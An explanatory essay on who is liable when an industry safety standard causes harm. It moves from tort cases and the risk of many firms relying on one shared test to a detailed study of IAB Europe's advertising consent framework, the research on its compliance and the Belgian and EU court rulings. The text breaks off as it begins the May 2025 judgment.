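# Accountability when an industry safety standard causes harm

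## How a shared safety standard can cause harm, and who can be made to answer

A safety standard is an agreed, written way of doing something that many organisations adopt to prevent a particular kind of harm. There are standards for the thickness of boiler walls, the screening of donated blood, the fire resistance of wall panels and the wording of privacy notices. Most of them work, but when a standard is defective, every organisation that follows it makes the same mistake. The people harmed then have to work out whether to blame the body that wrote the standard, the firms that followed it, the inspectors who checked those firms, or nobody. Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have given different answers in different industries. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same question, because they have begun to write shared safety policies and rely on shared tests.

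### Who writes standards, and why firms follow them

A standard setter writes and maintains a standard. It is often a trade association, whose members are firms in one industry, so the firms that write the standard must also follow it. An adopter is an organisation that follows the standard in its own products or services. A certifier checks adopters against the standard and issues a certificate or seal. One body can hold two of these roles. For example, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, writes standards for electrical goods and also tests products against them.

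Private bodies write far more safety standards than governments do. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, cites an official estimate of 32,000 private standards in the United States in 1983. Most dealt with dimensions and interchangeable parts, but Cheit estimated that thousands had serious consequences for the public. UL alone had more than 500 safety standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973. These figures are decades old.

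These standards are formally voluntary, but a firm may have little choice about following them. Cheit found that gas utilities generally refused to install or service an appliance without a certificate from the American Gas Association's laboratories, that large retailers wrote private standards into their purchase orders, and that cities copied UL's standards into their building codes. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, add that insurance and government procurement also put pressure on firms. A trade association can also bind its members through its own rules, and a state can make a licence conditional on the association's inspection, as New Jersey did for blood banks.

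In a German case, an Italian company called Fra.bo made copper fittings for water and gas pipes and needed a certificate from DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water trades. Other certificates were acceptable in theory, but in practice Fra.bo could get one only from DVGW. DVGW then added a 3,000-hour test in water at 110 degrees Celsius to its standard, and withdrew the certificate when Fra.bo did not apply for renewal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that this private association in reality controlled entry to the German market (Verbruggen, 2019, *Tort Liability for Standards Development in the United States and European Union*). A German appeal court later found DVGW liable for breach of contract, partly because the association could not explain why the test had to last 3,000 hours.

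### Three ways a standard does harm

A standard causes harm most simply when adopters follow it and the result is unsafe. Verbruggen describes a lawsuit by the parents of a girl who strangled in the inner cord of a window blind. They argued that the manufacturers' association had written a safety standard that overlooked that cord. Following a standard can also break the law without creating physical danger, as regulators found with the consent framework that much of Europe's online advertising industry adopted.

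A standard can also give false assurance. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), UL had been paid to test a type of fire extinguisher against its own standard, and had let the manufacturer attach a UL label. When an employee used one, it exploded and injured a co-worker. The label had helped to sell the extinguishers, and the local fire code allowed officials to treat a UL listing as proof that a model was suitable. The label and listing added to the harm of the bad design by giving people who might have looked for the fault a reason not to.

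Competitors may also use a standard to agree to do less. A firm that pays for an extra precaution alone may lose business to rivals that do not. If all of them settle on a modest standard, none has to worry about a safer competitor. Trade associations also need near-consensus, and a large member can threaten to leave. Cheit reports the hypothesis that standard setters therefore weaken their standards to the "lowest common denominator", but doubts that it holds generally, since utilities, retailers and city governments also want standards and have no reason to want weak ones. The hypothesis fits trade associations best. A standard can also restrict competition by being too strict. Fra.bo complained that a needless test kept its fittings out of Germany.

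### Ten firms and one test

Sharing a standard changes the pattern of failures even when it does not change the average number of failures. Suppose ten firms each test a similar product for the same hazard, and each test misses the hazard one time in ten. If the firms design their tests separately and the errors are independent, an average of one test misses the hazard (10 × 0.1 = 1), and the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

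If all ten firms instead adopt one shared test, exactly as good as the tests it replaces, there is a 90% chance that no firm misses the hazard and a 10% chance that all ten do. The expected number of misses is still 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

| | Ten independent tests | One shared test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of firms that miss | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm misses | about 35% | 90% |
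| Chance that all ten miss | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

A firm might reasonably prefer the shared test, since it makes a clean result across the whole industry much more likely. But as the bottom row shows, when the shared test fails, nobody finds the hazard, whereas with separate tests somebody almost certainly finds it and can warn the others.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for ten safeguards against an AI catastrophe and get the same two numbers. Their safeguards are stacked, so harm gets through only if all ten fail, whereas a miss by one firm can injure that firm's customers. Independent testing therefore makes an industry-wide blind spot very unlikely, but it does not prevent every injury among the ten firms' customers.

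Full independence is also rare, and small departures from it can greatly increase the risk. Suppose that for one hazard in ten, the firms' separate tests share a weakness and behave like a single test, but are otherwise independent. The chance that all ten miss a hazard rises from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. There is some evidence of shared weaknesses in AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure measures how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often they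 fail together, so it cannot be used directly in the calculation above. But it suggests that ten developers with ten tests may have fewer than ten independent chances of catching a problem.

Insurance offers a closer parallel to the shared test. The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to use certified risk models, and three vendors came to dominate the market for catastrophe models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reports survey data from Bermuda in which the share of insurers relying on a single model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The paper's simulation produced more defaults and lower industry profits when firms used too few models. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The mechanism is the one in the table, though a simulation cannot measure how large the danger is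 in the real market. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines the same tension in banking, where the assets that suit each bank may not be the ones that best protect the system from many failures at once.

A shared test may still be worth using because it may be better than what each firm would devise. If it misses one hazard in twenty, where each firm's own test would miss one in ten, the expected number of misses halves, but all ten firms still miss that one hazard in twenty together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes this trade-off for algorithms that are more accurate on individual cases but expose everyone to "correlated failures".

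In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing one algorithm is less dangerous than critics suppose. Their main example is hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. That argument does not apply to safety, because the number of people who get hurt is not fixed. They also argue that a fault may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome traces back to a single algorithm. This point does apply to safety, since one correction to a shared test can fix a fault at ten firms at once. But somebody has to look for the fault, and whoever wrote the test needs a reason to fix it, which depends largely on who pays if it goes uncorrected.

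### The routes to accountability

Regulators can fine an organisation, withdraw an approval or order a change of practice without waiting for a victim to sue. They can act only against those a statute covers, often the adopter that sells the product rather than whoever wrote the standard. In the late 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, tried to regulate private standard setting as a whole. Cheit records that the attempt failed, although the commission kept its power to pursue complaints about abuses of procedure.

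A negligence claim is a lawsuit in which an injured person argues that someone's lack of reasonable care caused the injury. Verbruggen finds that nearly all other kinds of injury claim against American standard setters have failed.

Product liability law requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It generally does not cover standard setters, because they neither make nor sell the goods. Verbruggen reads the EU's 1985 product liability directive this way, and American courts have mostly taken the same view. The exception is a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps. A federal court in New York was prepared to hold the whole industry and its trade association jointly liable, but other courts did not follow it. This matters because a manufacturer may be insolvent, or may have a defence if a statute required it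 to follow the bad standard, which may leave the victim with only the standard setter to sue.

Competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrict competition, and a standard is often an agreement among rivals. The complaint usually comes from a public enforcer or an excluded firm, and it can succeed even if the standard setter owed no one a duty of care.

Laws against deceptive claims cover what an organisation tells the public. Hurwitz and Lu cite consumer protection suits alleging that Tesla overstated what its driver-assistance systems could do. A certifier runs a similar risk if it uses its seal to promise more than its checks can support. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court allowed a claim over dangerously slippery shoes against the company that had awarded them the Good Housekeeping seal, reasoning that the seal's purpose was to persuade people to buy.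 Victims who sue over a misleading standard without a seal have a harder time, since they must usually show that they relied on it. One family, for example, had never heard of the plywood association behind the fire standard until after their house burned.

Public inquiries can gather documents and question witnesses across a whole industry, including people whom nobody could sue successfully. They can name those at fault and recommend changes to the law. They do not award damages or convict anyone, so their effect depends on what ministers, prosecutors and courts do afterwards.

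### What a negligence claim requires

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must establish that the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the injured person (duty), took less care than a reasonable person or organisation would have taken (breach), and caused the injury by doing so (causation). The usual remedy is money, called damages. In American courts the judge decides whether a duty exists, often before any trial, and the jury normally decides breach and causation. In *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), a claim against a swimming pool trade association, the Alabama Supreme Court said that a negligence action cannot succeed without a duty to the victim.

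Each of these steps is harder against a standard setter than against a manufacturer. In the window blind case, the parents had no dealings with the association, so it was debatable whether it owed their daughter a duty of care. To prove breach, they would need evidence about the drafting, such as proof that the association knew of similar accidents and left the text unchanged. On causation, the association could reply that the manufacturer chose the design, and that a better standard might have gone unread. Even if a victim wins on every point, the trade association may have little money to pay damages.

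### The tugs without radios

The best-known American case on following industry practice involves two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia and passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge with its cargo. Government forecasters at Arlington broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater after receiving the morning report or its equivalent, and the evening report forecast worse weather. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* received the evening report, because the only radios aboard were the masters' private sets, which did not work.

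In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tug owner argued that the towing business had not generally adopted radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand rejected this excuse. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required." A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of a coming storm. The appeal court upheld a decree making the tugs and the leaky barges jointly liable to the owners of the coal.

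The principle is broader than the facts required, because Hand also observed that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. Later courts have still adopted the broad version, and Hurwitz and Lu's survey of technology lawsuits found that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case. Marchant (2025) argues for something similar with self-driving cars. Conforming to a private safety standard should give the manufacturer a partial defense, he argues, and failing to conform should partly support the victim's claim.

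All of this concerns the adopter. The custom in *The T.J. Hooper* had no author to sue, because tug owners had gradually come to leave radio to their crews without any committee deciding it. A written standard has an identifiable author, who may have known about the danger and may have had the power to make a whole industry act on it. Hand's reasoning does not settle whether that author is liable too. The adopter's responsibility for its own choices is an argument against holding the author liable, but it is less persuasive where customers, insurers or licensing rules have left the adopter with no real choice, or where only the author had the accident reports.

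American courts have split on the point, though most claims against standard setters have failed because the court found no duty. In the window blind case, a federal court in Alaska found a duty, partly because the association had written its standard to protect young children. Bexis (2022), on a blog for defence lawyers, describes the opposite outcome in *DeLong*, a case about furniture that could tip over. The claimant sued two non-profit organisations for carelessly issuing and promoting a voluntary safety standard. The court held that they owed no direct duty to the people who bought the furniture, and that they had not taken on a duty by choosing to write the standard.

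## The advertising consent framework: how it works and what it led to

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is a standard for asking internet users in Europe whether companies may use their personal data for advertising, and for passing on their answers. Most people know it only as a kind of cookie banner. IAB Europe, the trade association for Europe's online advertising industry, wrote the standard and still runs it. Unlike the tug owners' custom, the TCF has a known author, a public register of adopters and several years of compliance tests, so it is possible to ask which breaches of the law came from the standard's text and which came from firms that ignored it.

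### Why the industry wrote it

Websites sell much of their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction that runs each time somebody opens a page. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes the process. The site offers its empty slot to an advertising exchange through an intermediary, and the exchange sends a "bid request" to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The request can contain the page's address, the visitor's location, year of birth, gender and interests, and identification numbers that let bidders recognise the person. Bidders then look for more information in other databases, because the bidder that knows most about a visitor can best judge what the visitor is worth. The winner shows its advertisement, but the losing bidders have also seen the information in the request.

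The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device for advertising. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if it has a good reason and the person's interests do not outweigh it. The two bases differ most when the user does nothing. A company relying on consent then cannot use the data, but one relying on legitimate interest can use it until the user objects.

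Bidders in an auction have no screen of their own on which to ask for consent, so the publisher (the operator of the website or app) has to ask on their behalf and tell all of them what the visitor answered. This is only practical if everybody uses the same categories and format. IAB Europe opened registration for its framework in April 2018, a few weeks before the GDPR took effect.

### One page visit

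Suppose a reader in Lyon opens a newspaper's website for the first time. The newspaper has hired a consent management platform, a company that supplies the banner and records the answers. The platform fills the banner from the Global Vendor List, a file that IAB Europe updates every Thursday. Vendors are the companies that want the reader's data. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, counts 953 of them in October 2026. Each entry gives the vendor's permanent number, the purposes for which it wants data, the legal basis it claims for each, and how long it keeps the data.

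The vendor makes these declarations itself. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2025) require the consent platform to display them unchanged but allow the newspaper to choose which vendors and purposes to offer.

The list has 11 standard purposes. Five now require consent: storing or reading information on the device, and four that involve building or using profiles to personalise advertising or content. For the other six, such as measuring how well an advertisement performs, a vendor may rely on legitimate interest instead. The reader cannot refuse three further "special purposes", which include security and fraud prevention.

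When the reader has chosen, the platform writes a TC String, a coded text that records which purposes and vendors the reader accepted and which version of the vendor list the banner used. The platform usually stores the string in a cookie, and other companies' code on the page can read it.

The newspaper's advertising slot now goes to auction. According to AdExchanger's *The TCF, IAB Europe's GDPR Workaround, Got Shot Down By Belgium's DPA*, the string goes to every bidder that evaluates the slot. Each bidder should look itself up in the string and use the reader's data only as far as the reader allowed. If it cannot read the string, it must assume it has no permission. It may pass the data to another vendor only if the string shows that the recipient has a legal basis.

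If the reader refuses, the platform writes a string that records the refusal. The string does not block anything itself, so it protects the reader only if the companies that receive it choose to respect the refusal.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

IAB Europe decides the policies, while IAB Tech Lab, the technical arm of the wider advertising trade body, maintains the specifications. Participants enter a contract with IAB Europe, which can therefore suspend or expel those that break the rules. The policies give IAB Europe different duties towards different participants.

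| Participant | What it decides | IAB Europe's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | Which vendors and purposes to offer | May review compliance, and can block the publisher by notifying consent platforms |
| Consent platform | How the banner looks and what it writes in the TC String | Must take reasonable steps to review compliance periodically, and can suspend or expel |
| Vendor | Its own purposes and legal bases, and whether it obeys the TC String | May review compliance, and can suspend or expel |

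The firm obligation to check thus covers the companies that supply banners but not those that receive the data. IAB Europe may also, but need not, report any participant to the data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. These regulators can fine companies under the GDPR even for conduct that the TCF's rules permit.

IAB Europe uses its enforcement powers. In 2019 it checked over 150 consent platforms and passed 131 (Bdaily, 2019). In 2025 it opened 587 procedures against vendors, up from 269 the year before, and temporarily suspended vendors 41 times, up from 23, according to PPC Land's *TCF enforcement more than doubled in 2025, IAB Europe report shows*. The increase came from extra checks on how long vendors' cookies last and what they are for. Outsiders can examine cookies in a browser, but it is much harder for them to see what a vendor does with a bid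 request on its own servers.

### Four disputed design choices

Critics object most to the use of legitimate interest for profiling. Until 2023, IAB Europe's rules let vendors claim it for all four personalisation purposes, so vendors could still profile a visitor who withheld consent unless the visitor objected separately. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that consent is the only legal basis that fits real-time bidding, and regulators have generally taken the same view of behavioural advertising.

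A second objection concerns the number of recipients. Consent is informed only if people can find out who will use their data and why. Spending one minute reading about each of the 953 vendors would take nearly 16 hours. Publishers decide whether to offer a shorter list, though the policies warn them that an "unjustifiably large number" of vendors may impair informed choice and increase legal risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that a shorter list would solve the problem, because they consider it difficult and perhaps impossible for a publisher to meet the GDPR's transparency requirements while using these auctions.

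Withdrawing consent is a problem because the data may already have been shared. A vendor must follow the most recent TC String it has received, but a company that bid for one page view and never encounters the reader again may not receive another. The policies partly address this by requiring vendors that cannot follow signals in real time to recheck them regularly and limit how long they keep the data. The reader still cannot recall data from companies that took part in an earlier auction.

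The TCF has no technical check that a consent string is accurate or that a vendor obeys it. AdExchanger pointed out that an employee of a publisher or consent platform could falsify strings to permit targeted advertising, and would have a financial incentive to do so.

### What later versions changed

Version 2.2, which IAB Europe (2023) launched on 16 May 2023, stopped vendors from selecting legitimate interest for the four personalisation purposes when they registered. Banners had to state the total number of vendors on the first screen, and publishers had to let users reopen the banner and withdraw consent easily. Vendors also had to declare how long they kept data for each purpose. But the new version dropped the requirements to keep records of consent and to remind users of their choices every 13 months (IAB Europe, *FAQ TCF v2.2*, 2023).

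Version 2.3 made a narrower change, adding a field to the TC String that lists the vendors the banner disclosed to the user. Previously, some vendors could not tell from the string whether the banner had shown their name, which mattered if they wanted to rely on legitimate interest for a special purpose. IAB Europe released version 2.3 in June 2025 and gave participants until 28 February 2026 to adopt it. Version 2.4 followed in July 2026 with clearer explanations in the banner, and IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026) gives mobile apps until February 2027 to add them.

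Much of the original design remains. Vendors declare their own legal bases, and publishers decide how many vendors to offer. Vendors can still rely on legitimate interest for six purposes, although some researchers argue that several of these, including measuring advertising performance, need consent. The changes to withdrawal made the banner easier to find again but did nothing about data that companies had already received, and a refusal still works only if vendors respect it.

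### What researchers measured

Matte and colleagues (2020) tested how websites used the framework in its first years. They crawled 22,949 websites, found the TCF on 1,426 and examined 560 of those closely. They judged that 54% of the 560 potentially breached EU law. For example, some sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, and others ticked the consent boxes in advance.

By 2023 the pattern had changed. Smith and colleagues refused consent on 2,230 TCF websites and found that most still claimed legitimate interest for personalisation, which the rules then allowed. An analysis of the TC Strings showed potential violations on only 1.3% of the sites. This low figure is not very reassuring, because it excludes those legitimate interest claims, which IAB Europe prohibited soon afterwards.

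In the most recent large test, reported in *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*, Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) downloaded 4,482 popular Android apps in early 2025 and confirmed that 576 of them used the TCF. In 550 of these, they refused everything in the banner and then monitored the app's traffic for 40 seconds. Refusing made almost no difference in this test. After a refusal, 364 of the 550 apps (66.2%) sent outside companies the phone's advertising identifier, a unique number that companies use to build profiles, compared with 367 (66.7%) when the researchers accepted everything. Those 364 apps make up only about 8% of all the apps downloaded.

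Another test by the same team, on 513 of the apps, had somewhat better results. Of these, 284 apps (55.3%) sent the identifier before the user had confirmed any choice. After the choice, 145 apps sent it when the user had refused and 217 when the user had accepted everything, so refusing appears to have had some effect. The researchers used a simulated phone, which may have changed how some apps behaved. They also did not look for identifiers that an app had encoded before sending, so the true figures could be higher.

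The best evidence on withdrawal comes from websites. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) accepted tracking on TCF sites and then withdrew consent. On 101 of the 136 sites where they could test this, at least one outside company received a string recording the consent but no string recording its withdrawal. On 45 of those sites, none of the companies that had received the consent string were sent the withdrawal. The figure of 101 may be too high, because companies can also learn of a withdrawal through a "listener" in the page's code, which the researchers could not observe. But on 68 sites, companies that had apparently not been told of the withdrawal kept setting cookies.

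The same study contains evidence in the framework's favour. Only 3 of 150 TCF sites still recorded consent after an outright refusal. Among the most visited websites, 43 of 56 with a recognised consent platform (77%) let users withdraw consent in at most one extra step, compared with 32 of 105 without one (30.5%). Some of these platforms may not have used the TCF, and firms that buy a consent platform may already care more about compliance, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the framework.

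Banners in general have improved too. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout the period, the share with a reject button rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The sample includes sites outside the TCF, and many banners were missing from the archived copies.

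Reject buttons spread at a similar pace on sites with and without consent platforms, and Dimova and colleagues attribute most of the change to website owners responding to regulators. In France, the use of reject buttons jumped soon after the data protection authority, the CNIL, sanctioned Google and Meta over the missing button. One of the paper's authors works at the CNIL, but the timing of the French increase supports the explanation.

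The industry is also introducing a broader signal, the Global Privacy Platform, which combines consent strings for several jurisdictions and can include a TC String for Europe. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested it on 7,896 websites from California in late 2025. In a baseline crawl without any opt-out, 82.7% of the advertisers they observed received neither the new string nor its American predecessor.

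That figure does not measure compliance in Europe, because Californian law lets companies sell data until the person objects. It does suggest that a new format has not ensured that opt-outs reach advertisers. Even when the researchers supplied opt-out strings on every page, half of the 20 busiest advertisers known to receive such strings got one in fewer than 10% of requests.

### Did the framework cause the breaches?

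IAB Europe is most obviously responsible for profiling under legitimate interest before TCF version 2.2. A vendor could openly declare legitimate interest as its legal basis, follow every TCF rule and still break the law as regulators understood it. Publishers could have excluded such vendors, but the standard presented the practice to all its users as acceptable.

Something similar may still be happening on a smaller scale. Morel and colleagues found that Google's consent platform, which supplied the banner in 90% of the TCF apps, turned on every legitimate-interest purpose by default. The TCF allows companies to rely on legitimate interest for those purposes, but the researchers argue that several require consent and that the default is unlawful.

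The policies, however, treat reading a phone identifier as access to the device, which requires consent. A vendor that reads one after the user refuses, without a legal exemption, breaks both the TCF's rules and the law. Some of the recipients may not have belonged to the framework, since publishers can also work with companies outside it.

The results for individual developers also suggest that the adopters bear responsibility. In the 40-second test, 238 developers had only apps that sent the identifier without consent, 131 had none that did, and 12 had some of each. Most of them used the same standard and the same Google platform, so neither can have made the breach unavoidable, though they may have made it easier. Morel and colleagues note that Google's instructions to developers suggested setting consent to "true" by default.

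Responsibility for failed withdrawals of consent is more evenly shared. The rules require vendors to obey the latest signal but do not ensure that they receive it. Publishers and consent platforms could do more to send updates, and IAB Europe could write a standard that requires them to.

For version 2.2, IAB Europe removed the option to claim legitimate interest for personalisation from the registration form. The correction seems to have reached every app in the sample, since none of the 576 claimed it. A change to the text can therefore remove a bad permission from a whole industry, which is the kind of advantage Hedden and Raghavan see in sharing one algorithm. But obeying a user's refusal depends on each company's conduct, and two-thirds of the apps did not obey it. A rule of this kind may change very little if nobody can check whether companies follow it.

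It is harder to know what would have happened without the TCF, but unlawful tracking did not depend on it. A study of 86,000 Android apps in 2021 and 2022 found that 28% sent personal data to outside companies without explicit consent, at a time when fewer than 3% of apps in a smaller sample used the framework. The rate among TCF apps in 2025 was higher, but those apps are more likely to carry advertising, so the comparison is weak evidence of the framework's effect.

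Without a common standard, publishers might have written their own banners, with mixed results. In 2024, 26.69% of the banners that websites built without a consent platform had a reject button, compared with 55.16% for the platform Cookiebot and 13.39% for the platform Cookies Consent. Many companies might also have stopped putting personal data into auctions, because they could not have shown that anyone had agreed. The TCF gave them a string that looked like proof of consent, which may have helped real-time bidding continue in its existing form. This is plausible, but no study has tested it, and it is a weaker claim than saying that the TCF created the tracking.

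IAB Europe replies that the framework helps companies comply and that each company remains responsible for its own conduct. Under the framework's policies, participation is "not a substitute" for meeting legal obligations, and the law prevails if it conflicts with the policies. In a reply to the Belgian regulator's decision against it, IAB Europe (2023) said that it merely managed the framework and complained that the regulator had assessed the TCF's minimum requirements without investigating what individual participants did.

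The complaint has some merit when apps ignore a user's refusal, because only an investigation of those apps and their vendors can establish who broke the rules. It has much less merit when companies profile users under legitimate interest, because IAB Europe had written that option into the standard.

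## The advertising consent framework before regulators and courts

IAB Europe's argument that it merely managed the framework became its main defence in a legal case that began with complaints in 2019 and is still unfinished. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. Regulators can also act against processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, but the GDPR gives them no power to fine an organisation simply for writing a bad standard. Belgium's data protection authority therefore had to show that IAB Europe was a controller of data that the organisation said it never saw.

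### The complaints and the decision of February 2022

The complainants were privacy researchers and campaigners in Ireland, Poland, the Netherlands and Belgium. The Belgian authority handled their complaints because IAB Europe has its only registered office in Brussels, and the authority in an organisation's home country normally leads a cross-border case. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) later relied partly on evidence from four of the complainants, who had each obtained a formal record of the framework in operation, such as a bailiff's report or a notarial deed.

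In November 2021 the authority sent a draft decision to 27 other European regulators, according to National Law Review's *Belgian DPA finds IAB Europe Transparency and Consent Framework violation GDPR*. It issued the final version on 2 February 2022. In that decision, the authority treated IAB Europe as a joint controller with publishers, consent platforms and vendors, and found several breaches.

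The most basic violation concerned the TC String. Nobody had asked users whether the framework could record their choices in a code and send it to a large number of companies, and the authority found no other legal basis for doing so. It also rejected both legal bases that the TCF offered to vendors, because users' consent was not specific or informed enough and the vendors' legitimate interests did not outweigh those of the users. The information in the banners was too general for people to foresee what would happen to their data, and nothing in the system ensured that a TC String was genuine. Finally, IAB Europe had no data protection officer, no full assessment of the framework's risks and no complete register of its processing, although its administrative duties as a controller included all three.

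The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit an action plan. After the authority approved the plan, IAB Europe would have six months to carry it out. It would owe €5,000 for each day it was past a deadline.

The plan had to cover eight orders. The first required IAB Europe to find a legal basis for the TC String and forbid participants to rely on legitimate interest. IAB Europe also had to protect the string against tampering, vet the companies that joined, stop platforms from ticking consent boxes in advance, and make them give users uniform information. The last three orders required it to appoint the missing data protection officer, carry out the missing risk assessment and create the missing register.

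The authority did not order IAB Europe to delete all the TC Strings already in circulation, because IAB Europe had no control over them once consent platforms had created them. It left it to publishers and platforms to stop using and delete any data they had collected unlawfully.

IAB Europe appealed in March 2022 to the Market Court, the section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that hears challenges to regulators' decisions. In September the court found that the authority had adopted the complainants' claims about the TC String without investigating them properly, and had not explained why it was the right regulator to lead the case. Before ruling on the breaches, the court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a TC String is personal data and whether IAB Europe is a controller.

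### The Court of Justice's test

On 7 March 2024, in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit*, the Court of Justice held that an industry body is a joint controller when its framework contains binding technical rules and detailed rules for storing and sharing the consent data, and when the body influences the processing for its own purposes and thereby determines, jointly with its members, the purposes and means of that processing. The conditions about the framework's rules describe the TCF. Joint control depends on the body's influence and its part in determining purposes and means, so a body with looser rules might still qualify on other facts.

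IAB Europe's opponents could easily show that the TCF set binding rules. Its specifications prescribed exactly how a consent platform should record a user's preferences and turn them into a string. No company had to join the TCF, but any company that joined had to follow the specifications. The Brussels Court of Appeal later rejected the description of the TCF as merely a standard because participants who choose to join must then process the data as the framework lays down.

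The requirement of detailed rules on storage and sharing distinguishes the TCF from a simple file format. IAB Europe defined what each character of the string meant, and its rules also covered where platforms stored the string, which companies could receive it and how vendors could read it. In version 2.0, some platforms could store it in a shared cookie on an internet domain that IAB Europe had registered and managed.

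The Court saw IAB Europe's own purpose as promoting the buying and selling of online advertising space. Kristof Van Quathem, a lawyer who represented IAB Europe, objected on the law blog Inside Privacy that a "purpose" this abstract could apply to many industry bodies. The objection has some force because trade associations usually write standards to benefit their members, so this element alone would exclude very few of them.

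The last element depends on real power over the processing. The Court noted that IAB Europe could suspend participants that broke the rules, which could lead to their exclusion from the framework and its assurance of legal compliance. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) describes this power as particularly relevant to the outcome. Joint control does not require equal control. The Brussels court held that IAB Europe still had influence even though publishers choose their vendors and vendors choose their purposes.

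The Court of Justice left the Brussels court to check the facts. There, much of the evidence against IAB Europe came from its own documents. Its published FAQ named it as the body responsible for the TCF's policies, and those policies required platforms to obey even its enforcement decisions. The judges also observed that only IAB Europe could fix the problems the authority had found. This comes close to a rule that whoever can correct a standard should answer for it, although the GDPR does not define a controller in those terms.

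### Why not seeing the data was no defence

IAB Europe argued that it could not link a TC String to anyone and had no access to the data its members processed. This raised separate questions of whether the string was personal data and whether a body without access to the data could be a controller.

A TC String records a user's choices but not their name. When a consent platform shows the banner, however, it also receives the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the string and address together can single out a person. The GDPR covers any means of identification that the controller or somebody else could reasonably use, so it did not matter that IAB Europe needed others' help to identify users. The Court of Justice added that IAB Europe's members had to give it identifying information if it asked.

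Van Quathem calls that last point a factual mistake, saying that IAB Europe neither receives such data nor has a right to it. The policies for version 2.0 appear to conflict with this claim. They required consent platforms to keep records of consent and give IAB Europe access on request, and required vendors to supply any information that IAB Europe reasonably needed to check their compliance. The Brussels court quoted both clauses. The law firm DLA Piper nevertheless considers it uncertain whether IAB Europe is still a controller under version 2.2.

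On the second question, the law defines a controller as whoever makes the decisions about the data, whether or not they hold it. If the definition required access to the data, an organisation could design a system that sent personal data to hundreds of companies and avoid all responsibility by not receiving any itself.

### Where the responsibility stops

The Court of Justice then held that IAB Europe's responsibility for the recording of a user's preferences in a TC String does not automatically extend to what companies later do based on those preferences, such as passing data on or showing personalised advertisements. Handling personal data usually involves several operations, and an organisation is a controller only for those whose purposes and means it helps to determine.

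When the reader in Lyon refuses profiling, IAB Europe shares responsibility for how the newspaper's consent platform records and circulates that refusal. If a bidder ignores the refusal and builds a profile, the bidder is responsible for the profile. IAB Europe shares that responsibility only if someone proves that it influenced why and how the bidder built the profile.

The Belgian authority argued that the TCF existed to serve OpenRTB, one of the most widely used technical protocols for real-time bidding, and that IAB Europe was therefore also jointly responsible for processing under OpenRTB. The Brussels Court of Appeal rejected the argument, mainly because the authority had prepared it badly. In its 2022 decision, the authority had called IAB Europe a joint controller of the later processing in one passage and denied that it was a controller in that context in another. The authority's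 own inspectors had also concluded that it was not a controller there. The complainants had limited their case to the TCF, and nothing in the file showed that IAB Europe controlled processing that took place entirely under OpenRTB.

Until 2023, IAB Europe's rules let vendors claim legitimate interest for profiling, and a claimant could argue that this influenced the profiling itself. The Brussels court did not examine this argument in detail, so a better-prepared case might end differently. The courts have not held IAB Europe responsible for the profiling, although that is where it contributed most clearly to unlawful advertising.

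### Two victories on one day

The Brussels court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. Using its power to replace the authority's decision with its own, it corrected the two procedural faults without sending the case back.

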